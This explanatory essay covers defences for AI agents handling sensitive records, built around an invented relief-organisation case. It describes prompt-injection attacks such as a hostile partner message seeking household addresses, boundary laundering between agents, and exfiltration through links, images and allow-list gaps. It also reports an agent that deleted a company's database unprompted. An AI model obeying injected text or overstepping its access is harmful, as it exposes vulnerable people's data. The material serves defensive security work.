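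Separate agents, like separate credential brokers, can fail together if they share an administrator account, and one faulty update could also reach all eight agents. Separation also prevents agents from giving some answers they otherwise could. Sibo Liu (2026) compared ways of storing what an agent learns in conversations with different people in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*. With a separate memory for each conversation, the agent found 74% of the facts that the current participants were entitled to, compared with 97% for a shared memory with a check on who was present. For example, an agent with separate memories couldn't use a fact from a group chat that included Bob when it later spoke to Bob alone.

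### Filtering before the search

Many agents find information through retrieval, in which software searches a collection for the passages most relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. If the collection covers several compartments, the software can filter the passages before or after the search.

Suppose an operator cleared for one district searches for "road washed out". The software searches all 8 districts, takes the 10 best results, then removes those from the other seven. If relevant results are evenly spread, the operator keeps on average

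10 × 1/8 = 1.25 results

The chance that she gets none is (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%, even if her district has many reports about the road. Fetching 80 results instead would leave her with 10 on average, but about 45% of searches would still give her fewer than 10. Filtering before the search avoids this problem because the software ranks only her district's reports and returns the best 10.

Filtering after the search can lose far more relevant results in a large collection than in a small one. When Arceo and Narsing filtered this way, the share of relevant results that reached the top five fell from 100% in a collection of 100 passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000. Sibo Liu found no loss from filtering afterwards, but in that test the software fetched 20 results, and at most eight facts about other people could compete with the right ones for those places. A deployer who tests such a filter on a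 small sample may therefore miss the problem.

A filter that runs after the search handles data that the user shouldn't see. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems, cites one by Namboothiri in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. The harm depends on what happens between the search and the filter. If a model ranks the results or a log records them, the restricted text leaves its compartment before the filter can remove it.

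The filter should be a fixed rule. In one study in the survey, a rule inside the database reduced leaks between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. In another, an AI filter that judged each user's role did slightly worse than a fixed rule. Even a fixed rule relies on correct labels, and some defences failed when researchers corrupted 5% to 10% of the labels. Separate databases don't solve this problem, because a clerk who enters the wrong district puts the record in the wrong database.

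Filtering before the search still leaves a subtle leak if the districts share an index. Keyword search usually gives more weight to rare words, and a shared index measures rarity across all eight districts. If many records elsewhere mention "cholera", the word gets less weight in District 4's searches, which can change the order of the results. An operator who noticed the change might guess there was an outbreak elsewhere. Sibo Liu's system does not prevent this leak. Preventing it would require separate statistics for each audience, which separate indexes provide.

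### Where separation leaks

A useful test for leaks is to plant a canary, an invented record with a name that appears nowhere else. The relief organisation could add one to District 3's database, let the agents do ordinary work in all eight districts, then search for the name outside that database.

| Place | How a leak shows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation memory | The agent mentions a household from another district | Ask about the canary from another district, including yes-or-no questions |
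| Cache | Two districts get the same answer when they should get different ones | Ask the same question from both, and compare the answers and response times |
| Log | One file contains records from several districts | Search the logs for the canary |
| Embeddings | The index still holds a deleted record | Delete the canary, then inspect the index and its backups |
| Shared sub-agent | Its messages include details its job doesn't require | Read the messages and search them for the canary |
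| Fine-tuned model | The model knows a restricted record without searching for it | Turn off retrieval and ask about the canary used in training |

Searching for a name misses a leak that describes the household without using that name, so someone also needs to read a sample of the output.

Tests have shown that attackers can extract users' data from an agent's shared memory. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) reports attacks on two agents that ran on GPT-4o, each with a memory of 200 earlier requests from its users. With 30 prompts, the researchers extracted 50 requests from an agent for health records and 26 from a shopping agent. Shared memory can also leak data without an attack. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns one scientist's preferred methods and saves them in a shared guide.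 When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent may reveal the scientist's unpublished work.

Telling a model who may know what doesn't reliably keep data separate. *GateMem* (2026) tests agents that share a memory among many people in hospitals, offices, schools and households. When GPT-5.4 had the full history and the access rules, it broke the rules in 10.4% to 33.9% of the relevant checks, depending on the setting. When it saw only entries retrieved by a search that used the access rules, it broke them in 9.4% to 19.9% of checks. But in the medical setting, it then answered only 37.1% of legitimate questions properly, compared with 64.8% when the search ignored the access rules and 91.4% when the model had the full history. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may do better, but keeping data separate would still depend on their judgement.

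Sibo Liu's approach removes that judgement. Each memory has a label listing the people present when the agent recorded it, and the software adds the memory to a prompt only if everyone now present is on the list. In 10,000 invented conversation histories, a search without these labels put forbidden facts into 82% of prompts, while a search with them put none into 200,000 prompts. This result mostly confirms that the software followed its rule, and a mistake about who is present would still cause a leak.

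*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another experiment, MemLeak, in which any one of three measures stopped a shared memory from returning another user's entries: dividing the store, filtering by owner, or checking ownership of the results. However, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Isolated but Exposed* that an agent with a separate memory for each user may still include remembered details in calls to an outside tool.

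Caches can leak data between compartments and are easy to overlook. A cache saves an answer so that the system can reuse it when someone asks the same question again. If it stores answers by question alone, an operator in District 4 who asks for "tomorrow's first stop" might get the address that District 3 received a minute earlier. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a study of security in the Model Context Protocol, suggests turning off cache sharing between users. An unusually fast reply may also reveal that someone else has already asked the question.

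Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that software can find passages on similar subjects. An attacker who copies them can sometimes use a trained model to reconstruct the text. In one study that Liu and Wang's team surveyed, encrypting the embeddings cut the overlap between the original and reconstructed text from 83 to 12 on a 100-point scale. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that some databases only mark an embedding as deleted and leave it readable in the index. It proposes encrypting each user's embeddings with a separate key, storing the key away from the index and destroying it when the user asks for deletion.

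Anyone testing whether encryption prevents reconstruction should first confirm that the reconstruction works on unprotected data. In the same study's test on medical notes, the reconstruction recovered almost nothing even without protection, so a low score after encryption would be very little evidence that the encryption worked.

Sub-agents that serve several compartments can collect data from all of them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient a harmless appointment confirmation but sent the patient's full medical record to another agent. Across 1,000 scenarios, the paper found unnecessary sensitive data in 27.2% of final answers, 46.7% of shared memories and 68.8% of messages between agents. The tests used older models, such as GPT-4o. They also counted data as leaked even if no outsider saw it, so the figures measure unnecessary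 copying more than theft, but they show why checking only final answers is inadequate. The relief organisation could start a new translation sub-agent for each district and send it only the text that needs translating.

Leaks from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on an organisation's own data, are the hardest to repair. The training can store parts of a record in the model's weights, where no filter can separate them by district. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) mentions the option of training a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each access group. Liu and Wang's survey includes research on recovering data from adapters, so an adapter needs the same protection as the records it was trained on. A few failed attempts to extract a canary, a test record planted in the training data, don't prove that a model is safe. The relief agent can look up addresses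 when it needs them, so there is little reason to train a model on them.

### No reading up, no writing down

A similar problem arose in the 1970s in military computer systems that held data of several classifications. Bell and La Padula, at the American research organisation MITRE, set out two rules for such systems. Each program and piece of data has a label, L, made up of a level, such as public or restricted, and a set of categories, such as districts. One label is at least as high as another, written L₁ ≥ L₂, if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's.

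| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No reading up | A program may read only data labelled at or below its own label | s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o) |
| No writing down | A program may write only to places labelled at or above its own label | s may write to o only if L(o) ≥ L(s) |

Here, s is the program and o is the data. In the invented case, District 4's agent has the label (restricted, {District 4}). It can read public road reports and its own district's records. It can't read District 3's records, because its label doesn't include that category. It also can't write to a public notice board, even if it seems to be behaving well.

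The rules are so strict that an agent labelled for all eight districts couldn't send a route sheet to a driver cleared only for District 4. The organisation could run the agent in separate sessions, each labelled for one district, but this works only if the agent remembers nothing from earlier sessions. The rules protect secrecy but not accuracy, since they allow a program with a low label to write false information into a store with a higher one.

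When an agent combines information, the result needs a label that carries the restrictions of every source. Sibo Liu's system limits a summary of two conversations to people who took part in both. *Always-On Agents* (2026) states the same principle for shared memory, where no write may add anyone to the group that can see the information. Software can also attach such labels to text in an agent's context and track them as the agent works.

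### One-way transfer and the release of summaries

Hardware can enforce part of the rule against writing down. A data diode connects two networks with a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so data can't travel back. The relief organisation could use a diode to send public road and weather reports into the network that holds household records, and no address could leave through it.

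With a diode, the sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived, so it numbers the files, adds checksums and sends each one several times, and software on the receiving side looks for gaps. Ordinary web requests don't work because they need a reply, so the agent can't look up an address on an outside mapping service. The organisation would have to send in a complete map beforehand, which also stops the mapping company from learning which houses the agent looks up. A diode doesn't check whether the reports are true, and someone can still carry data out on a USB stick.

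Some information still has to leave its compartment. Drivers need routes and donors want reports, but the rule against writing down forbids sending either, so the organisation needs a controlled exception. In Sibo Liu's system, an authorised person can release one item to one group, and the permission doesn't extend to anything an agent later derives from that item.

A summary in new words can reveal as much as a quotation, so a reviewer has to check which facts it contains. Liu and Wang's team tested this with 192 documents and a filter that removed passages matching the source text. The filter eliminated the copying of long passages, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from the model Qwen3-8B's answers.

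A fixed form is safer for donor reports than free text from a model that has read every record. Ordinary software can fill in the number of deliveries per district, and a person at head office can approve the finished form. The form should leave out small counts, because "one household in the village received insulin" may identify a family.

### When permitted facts reveal a protected one

Leaving out small numbers doesn't solve the problem of aggregation, in which someone combines permitted facts to learn a protected one. Suppose the relief organisation's agent may give out any count of at least 10, and an operator asks two questions:

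1. How many households in the village receive insulin? The answer is 12.
2. How many receive it, leaving out the house by the mill? The answer is 11.

Both counts are above the limit, but subtracting one from the other shows that the household by the mill receives insulin. Checking each query separately misses this because neither answer contains the protected fact. To catch it, the software would have to compare each new answer with everything the operator already knows, including facts she learned elsewhere.

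Few studies test for this kind of attack. Of the 118 studies in Liu and Wang's survey, 51 allowed the attacker only one query, and only 11 let the attacker make several and adapt them to the answers. A defence with an excellent published score may therefore never have been tested against more than one query.

The simplest remedy is to publish one fixed set of totals and refuse custom counts. Everyone then gets the same numbers, and the organisation can check them together before release. Another is differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers and limits how much all the answers together can reveal about any one record. The limit is called ε, and a lower value gives stronger protection. Private-RAG, a system from Liu and Wang's team, stops using a document once its share of the limit runs out. It answered hundreds of queries at an ε of about 10, where simpler accounting would have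 needed an ε of about 1,000. An ε of 10 is still a weak guarantee, because under the basic definition it allows one record to change the probability of an answer by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Noise also suits only totals, not details that must be exact, such as the address a driver needs.

If operators need custom counts, the organisation can keep a history of each person's questions and refuse any that overlap too closely with earlier ones. Two operators could get around this by asking one question each and comparing the answers. The organisation could prevent this by keeping a shared history for the whole local team, but would also block some honest requests.

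## Keeping hostile content away from sensitive access

Compartments limit which records an agent can read, but they don't protect the records it needs for its work. In the invented relief case, the District 4 agent holds 20 addresses for batch 7. It also reads messages from partner charities about closed roads, and it can send texts and email. Anyone who gets a message into its mailbox could try to make it send out those addresses, and if that worked, the agent would be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

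### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against giving an agent all three parts of the trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into fetching the data and sending it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

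Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It says that within one session an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes something or communicates externally

A new session starts with a fresh context that doesn't include the earlier text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent.

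The Rule of Two differs from the trifecta mainly in its last property, which includes making changes. If a hostile message makes the relief agent drop a household from tomorrow's batch, the attack steals no data, so the trifecta doesn't cover it. The Rule of Two does, because the batch has changed. Willison (2025) welcomed the rule for this reason in *New prompt injection papers*.

The relief organisation could satisfy the rule in three ways:

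| What the agent keeps | What the organisation takes away | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Outside messages. Staff enter road closures on a form | A clerk copies hostile text into the form |
| A and C | Household records. The agent sees only record numbers and rough locations | A false report sends a truck down a dangerous road |
| A and B | Sending and editing. An operator sends each route herself | The agent gives the operator false advice |

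The middle row illustrates an objection that Willison raised soon afterwards in a Hacker News discussion of *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025). He pointed out that an agent with untrusted inputs and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says that it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers. The PocketOS agent, which deleted a company's database without any hostile message, would have satisfied the rule.

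Memory can also undermine the rule. If the relief agent saves notes on a partner's message and loads them the next day, the new session contains untrusted text from the start.

Meta allows an agent to switch properties during a session if it can't switch back. The relief agent could read partners' messages first, then lose its ability to send or edit anything before it opens the household records. It couldn't regain that ability in the same session, because the hostile text would still be in its context.

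Human supervision is weaker than it sounds. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a study Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic calculates that Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks actions without asking the user each time, would have stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. The relief organisation's approvers know the deliveries and have more at stake than paid testers, but they may stop reading requests after seeing hundreds of harmless ones.

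### A planner that never sees the message

Another approach keeps all three properties in the system but divides them between two models. One model plans the work and never receives untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, and Debenedetti and colleagues developed it into a system called CaMeL in 2025.

Suppose a partner charity's account sends the relief agent a message saying that the north bridge in District 4 is closed until Friday. The message also includes a request to send the addresses of all households due for a visit this week to a new "coordination" mailbox. An operator who hasn't read the message asks the agent to check the partner's latest message for closed roads, replan batch 7 and text the driver the new route.

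In CaMeL, the planner turns her request into a short program, which might look like this:

```
message = read_latest_message("partner charity")
closed  = reader("Which roads are closed?", message)
route   = plan_route(batch = 7, avoid = closed)
text_driver(batch = 7, text = route)
```

1. The planner writes the program from the operator's request and the descriptions of the tools. It has not seen the partner's message.
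2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the message and stores it without showing it to the planner.
3. The reader extracts the closed roads. It has no tools, so it can't send anything, even if the request for addresses fools it.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. It marks `closed` as depending on an outsider's message, and `route` as depending on both that message and the household records.
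5. Before the text goes out, the interpreter checks it against a policy. Here, the policy might be that a route may go only to the driver assigned to that batch.

The request for addresses fails because no line of the program sends them to the partner, and the message can't add one. But the message can still influence the result. The reader might accept a false report that the bridge is closed, and if the program had a line that cancelled the batch in that case, the report could cancel 20 deliveries. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, where untrusted data can affect which of the planner's paths the program takes but can't create a new one.

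The policy becomes more important when the request is vague. If the operator asked the agent to "send the partner whatever they need", the planner might write a program that takes both the list of records and the recipient from the message. Every step would then follow the plan, and only the policy would stop the agent from sending out the addresses. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL blocks the transfer even if an attacker has changed the recipient's address.

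### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the planner choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, as an ordinary agent does. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label records whether an untrusted source could have influenced the data, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. The previous section's rules against reading up and writing down use labels similarly.

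FIDES could handle the same request and message as follows:

1. The planner asks for the partner's message. The text is untrusted, so FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks a separate model without tools whether the message reports a closed road. That model may answer only yes or no.
3. The planner looks at the answer. It comes from an untrusted message, but a single yes or no can't contain an instruction, so the policy can allow the planner to act on it.
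4. The planner asks the separate model for the names of the closed roads. FIDES stores them in another variable, which the planner passes to the route tool without reading it.
5. FIDES checks the labels before it texts the route to the driver.

The planner can also open the whole message, in which case FIDES marks the planner's context as untrusted. The request for addresses might lead the planner to call the email tool, but FIDES would refuse the call because its policy permits actions with consequences only from a trusted context.

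When FIDES combines two pieces of data, x and y, it works out the new labels like this:

readers of the result = readers of x ∩ readers of y

possible writers of the result = writers of x ∪ writers of y

A result that combines two sources is open only to people who could read both, and anyone who could have written either source may have influenced it. The limit on readers can block legitimate work. Suppose head office, the local operators and the driver may read the addresses in batch 7, but only head office and the operators may read the partner's message. The driver may not then see a route based on both, and FIDES would block a text sending it to him. To allow the text, the organisation would have to label road reports as readable by drivers.

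FIDES controls direct copying of data, but an observer may still learn something from the agent's actions. If the relief agent contacts a clinic only when a batch includes a household that receives insulin, the clinic learns from even an empty message that the batch includes such a household.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. Researchers hide hostile instructions in the data the agent reads, then count how often it carries them out. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the benchmark with GPT-4o. They measured the share of tasks completed in separate runs without attacks.

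| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50% | 65% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks for both kinds of agent. Hiding untrusted text in variables let the agent complete more tasks under those checks, on average about 8 percentage points more than the ordinary agent. That was still far fewer than an unprotected agent completed. A stronger model narrowed the gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

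The zeros depend partly on how Costa and colleagues set up the test. They marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could come through a field they had wrongly trusted. A deployer doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from. The researchers also left out a few attacks that the benchmark had counted as successful, including some that changed the wording of a text without causing a forbidden action. For the relief organisation, a changed text could tell a driver that a mined road was clear.

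The policy interferes with some types of task more than others. The agent has to see the data before it can decide what to do in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks, but in only 5% of the office tasks. Many of the banking failures came from tasks that tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the policy should prevent. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that it is often useful for an agent to follow new instructions it finds along the way, and that whether this is an attack depends on who wrote the instructions and how far they change the task. FIDES is well suited to tasks like checking a message for closed roads, but not to tasks like doing whatever a partner asks.

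*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing about as many tasks as without it. Newer tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues show a larger drop in completed tasks and a gap in the protection.

### When one agent passes hostile text to another

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates tasks to others. In one experiment, a coordinating agent fetched job applicants' details through a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. All three agents ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The database contained a hostile instruction to email the details to an outsider.

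That instruction never reached the planners of the first two agents. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. That planner then wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because the text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to the next. The relief organisation would face the same problem if its planning agent pasted a partner's words into a request to the agent that texts drivers.

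Multi-CaMeL divides each request between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving planner can read the instruction but not the variables' contents. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so agents can pass text from a message or database only as a variable.

They tested both versions on MultiAgentDojo, which splits AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with 949 attacks for each model and setup.

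| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering. The tests ran without any data policies, so they measured only whether hostile text could change the agents' plans.

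On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Most failures happened because the planner had to write the whole program before seeing the data. In some cases, a sub-agent couldn't find the requested data and returned something similar, such as figures for a different period, and the program continued anyway. A relief agent could similarly plan a route from last week's road report, so its program should check the date and district of every report.

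The interpreter also has a flaw, which Garby and colleagues identified in 2026. For example, a program might set `urgent` to "no" and change it to "yes" only if a message mentions medicine. If the message doesn't, the interpreter may treat `urgent` as trusted, even though the message determined its value. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so an attack could still succeed despite the zeros in the table.

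### Limiting the ways out

An outbound channel is any way for data to leave the agent's environment. Email is one, but Willison notes that an agent can also leak data by loading an image or giving the user a link to click, because the web address can contain the stolen information. He considers outbound channels the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

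A common restriction is an allow-list of approved destinations. Researchers have found ways around several such limits, which Willison has collected:

| Product | Limit | How data could still leave | A tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Only approved sites | An approved site accepted uploads to an attacker's account | Approve the account as well as the site |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Images only from approved sites | One approved domain had expired, and researchers registered it | Review the list and remove unused entries |
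| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | Email to the user's own inbox without approval | Opening the email loaded images from an outside site | Send plain text without images or links |
| Claude's web tool | Only links from the user, a search or an earlier page | The agent's choice of links spelled out private details | Don't let the agent follow links from pages it has read |

The last case shows that an agent can leak data without writing any of it down. A choice among 26 links can reveal one letter, or log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. Identifying one of the relief organisation's 40,000 households takes log₂ 40,000 ≈ 15.3 bits, so four such choices would be enough. Researchers used this method to extract a user's name, home city and employer from Claude, and Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

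Name lookups can leak data too. Before a computer connects to a site, it usually asks a name server for the site's numerical address. The owner of a domain can see lookups for names within it, and those names can contain data. A firewall that checks only the connection may block it after the lookup has already carried the data out. The agent's machine should therefore have no general access to name lookups. A proxy outside the agent's control can look up approved names and refuse all others.

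The relief agent needs few outbound channels. Its `text_driver` tool can take a batch number and get the driver's phone number from the dispatch office, so the agent never chooses a recipient. Ordinary software can fill in a fixed form with the stops and roads, so the agent has little opportunity to include hidden text. The organisation can download maps and road reports on a schedule rather than at the agent's request. If a partner needs a reply, an operator can write it.

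In June 2026, OpenAI began offering a ready-made version of this approach, ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests that could carry private data to an attacker. OpenAI says that hostile text can still reach the model and make its answers less accurate. OpenAI's security chief recommends the mode for people at higher risk because of who they are or the data they handle, which would include the relief organisation's staff.

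### Why a good filter can still fail

Many products try to detect hostile text before the agent reads it or obeys it. A filter that catches 99% of attacks sounds strong, but an opponent can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a 1% success rate, 200 attempts give

P = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

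| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

An opponent could send 200 messages in an afternoon. Real attempts aren't fully independent. Repeating a blocked message may achieve nothing, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Christodorescu and colleagues add that attackers can use search methods to find harmless-looking text that gets past a model's checks.

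In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one, and Willison reports that the attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Newer models have done much better in some tests. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the versions of Claude Code available in July 2026, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

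Willison wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that Anthropic has solved the problem. He doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose setup instructions look normal. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would also be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, 200 attempts would have a better than even chance of producing at least one success. Peters-Gill and colleagues are similarly cautious about GPT-5.5, which, without CaMeL, resisted every attack in their test. They point to a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every leading model tested.

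A filter is still worth having, particularly if the organisation also limits the number of attempts. The relief agent could accept messages only from known partners and, after blocking a message, stop reading that account until a member of staff has phoned the partner. An opponent would then need to take over a new partner account after each failure. With five accounts and a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 5%. If an attempt succeeds, the damage depends on what the agent can reach. In this design, it can reach 20 addresses but cannot email them.

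## Preparing for seized equipment and lost connections

The limits described so far work only on machines that the relief organisation controls. A soldier who takes a field laptop can try to read the disk directly instead of tricking the agent. Poor connections make this harder to prepare for. The agent has to contact the authorisation server to renew its short-lived tokens, but the invented relief operation may lose its connection for up to 72 hours. During that time, head office may not know that someone has taken the laptop.

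### Three ways to get through an outage

The agent can stop when the connection fails, carry credentials that outlast the outage, or carry a small package of data and permissions for the next few days.

Stopping protects the records and suits work that can wait, such as donor reports. But a 48-hour outage would hold up 400 deliveries.

A long-lived credential rarely helps during an outage. The household database is abroad, so the laptop can't reach it without a connection, whatever credential it holds. To keep working, the team would also need a local copy of the data. The credential is useful only if the authorisation server fails while the database is still reachable, and a backup authorisation server would be a safer fix for that. If the laptop is stolen, the thief can take it to a town with a working connection and use the credential there.

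A field package limits that copy. For the relief agent, it could contain:

- the addresses and needs of households due for a delivery
- a map and the latest road reports
- a list of the batches the agent may plan, with an expiry time and head office's signature
- the public key that the laptop needs to check the signature

The package has no credential for the household database. When the connection returns, the laptop sends its list of completed deliveries to an inbox where it can add files but not read them. Head office checks the list before updating the database, since someone may have tampered with the laptop while it was offline.

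The expiry time stops the agent from planning old batches, but anyone who has copied and decrypted the addresses can keep them permanently.

### How large the package should be

A 24-hour package holds 200 records, and a 72-hour package holds at most 600, or 1.5% of the 40,000 records. The table compares the options for a 48-hour outage that begins just after head office has refilled the package. It excludes any batch that was already open.

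| Option | Deliveries missed | Most records a thief could read |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the connection fails | 400 | 0 |
| Long-lived database credential | 400 | 40,000, once the thief gets online |
| The same credential and a full copy of the data | 0 | 40,000 |
| 24-hour package | 200 | 200 |
| 72-hour package | 0 | 600 |

The 24-hour package covers fewer deliveries the longer it has been since the last refill. If head office refills it every morning and the connection fails just before a refill, the package is empty and the team misses all 400 deliveries. A 72-hour package would still hold 400 records, exactly enough for the outage.

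But the larger package puts more households at risk every day, even when the connection works. At the invented 5% chance of a laptop seizure in a year, its 400 extra records add 20 to the expected number lost. If there is one 48-hour outage a year, the larger package saves 200 deliveries, so it is the better choice unless exposing a household is more than ten times as harmful as missing its delivery. That could easily be true where an armed group punishes people for accepting aid. If such outages happen every month, exposure would have to be more than 120 times as harmful for the smaller package to be better.

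Deleting each record after delivery reduces the 72-hour package to 400 records after one day and 200 after two. Ordinary deletion can leave readable traces on a flash drive, so it is safer to encrypt each batch with its own key and destroy that key once the batch is delivered.

Head office could also encrypt each day's 200 records with a different key and send only the first day's key with the package. Each later key could come from a code of 12 words chosen at random from a list of 2,048, which gives 12 × log₂ 2,048 = 132 bits, far too many to guess. When the data connection is down, an operator phones head office and an approver reads out the day's code. The laptop carries 600 records, but a thief can read only 200 of them. If no call gets through, deliveries stop after the first day, as they would with the 24-hour package. An eavesdropper who hears the code still needs the laptop to use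 it.

### Running the agent without a network

Many agents depend on a large model in a data centre, so they need a substitute when they lose their connection. In *Disconnected but resilient*, Meyer and Larmanjat (2026) recommend that an agent switch to a smaller model on the device and keep its current context. They work for Google Cloud and suggest Google's own models, Gemini for the cloud and Gemma for the device.

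Keeping the context could defeat the purpose of making the package small, because the context may include records for households the team has already visited. The relief organisation would do better to start the local model with only the package.

Washington Technology's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* describes WarClaw, a military agent from Edgerunner AI whose models are smaller than the best-known ones and can run without an internet connection. The company is working with the US Navy to put its software on submarines and warships. The article's account of the agent's abilities comes mostly from the company and its founder.

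A small model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up 4 GB and fits on an ordinary laptop. But small models tend to be less reliable. In the tool-choice test by Yang and colleagues, a model of about this size turned to high-privilege tools too early far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The local agent should therefore have fewer tools than the connected one. For example, it could plan routes and mark deliveries as complete, but not write messages that the laptop sends automatically when the connection returns.

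The local agent also misses updates, so a road report from the start of the outage could be three days old by the end. Meyer and Larmanjat want agents to recognise missing data instead of inventing it, but ordinary software can handle part of this by rejecting any road report older than a day unless an operator confirms it.

Head office can't stop the agent remotely during an outage either. Meyer and Larmanjat argue that organisations need a way to halt a misbehaving agent even then, but they don't give a method. The signed list of batches is a partial solution, because the agent runs out of permitted work after three days. An operator can also switch off the laptop, but neither measure stops an opponent who controls its software.

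An opponent who seizes the laptop also gets the model. If the model is publicly available, this reveals no secret, but the opponent can test hostile messages against an exact copy of the agent until one works. This is another reason to consider ordinary route-planning software instead for simple deliveries.

### What the EP-3E carried to Hainan

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The damaged EP-3E made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming*, stripped the aircraft of its classified equipment.

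A team from the Navy and the NSA finished a review of the losses that July, available as The Intercept's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017). The team found that the designers of the encryption equipment had assumed an opponent would capture it one day, whereas planners had assumed the crew would destroy or protect intelligence files and software in time. The encryption equipment's security depended on keys that normally changed daily, and the United States replaced all but one of the keys involved within 15 hours of the landing.

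That assumption failed. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) describes how crew members tore up papers by hand because they had no shredder, and stamped on laptops in ways that left the data recoverable. They smashed screens and controls but left the more important signal processors. Only one crew member had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. They had about 40 minutes between the collision and the landing, though only about 20 after the pilot decided to land. The reviewers concluded this was enough time to throw everything sensitive out of the aircraft.

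Much of the material didn't need to be there. The aircraft carried nearly a month's worth of top-secret keys, most of which wouldn't be used until well after the flight. It also carried the names, addresses and social security numbers of intelligence staff who weren't aboard. Nobody had a complete inventory, so the reviewers had to rely partly on the crew's memories.

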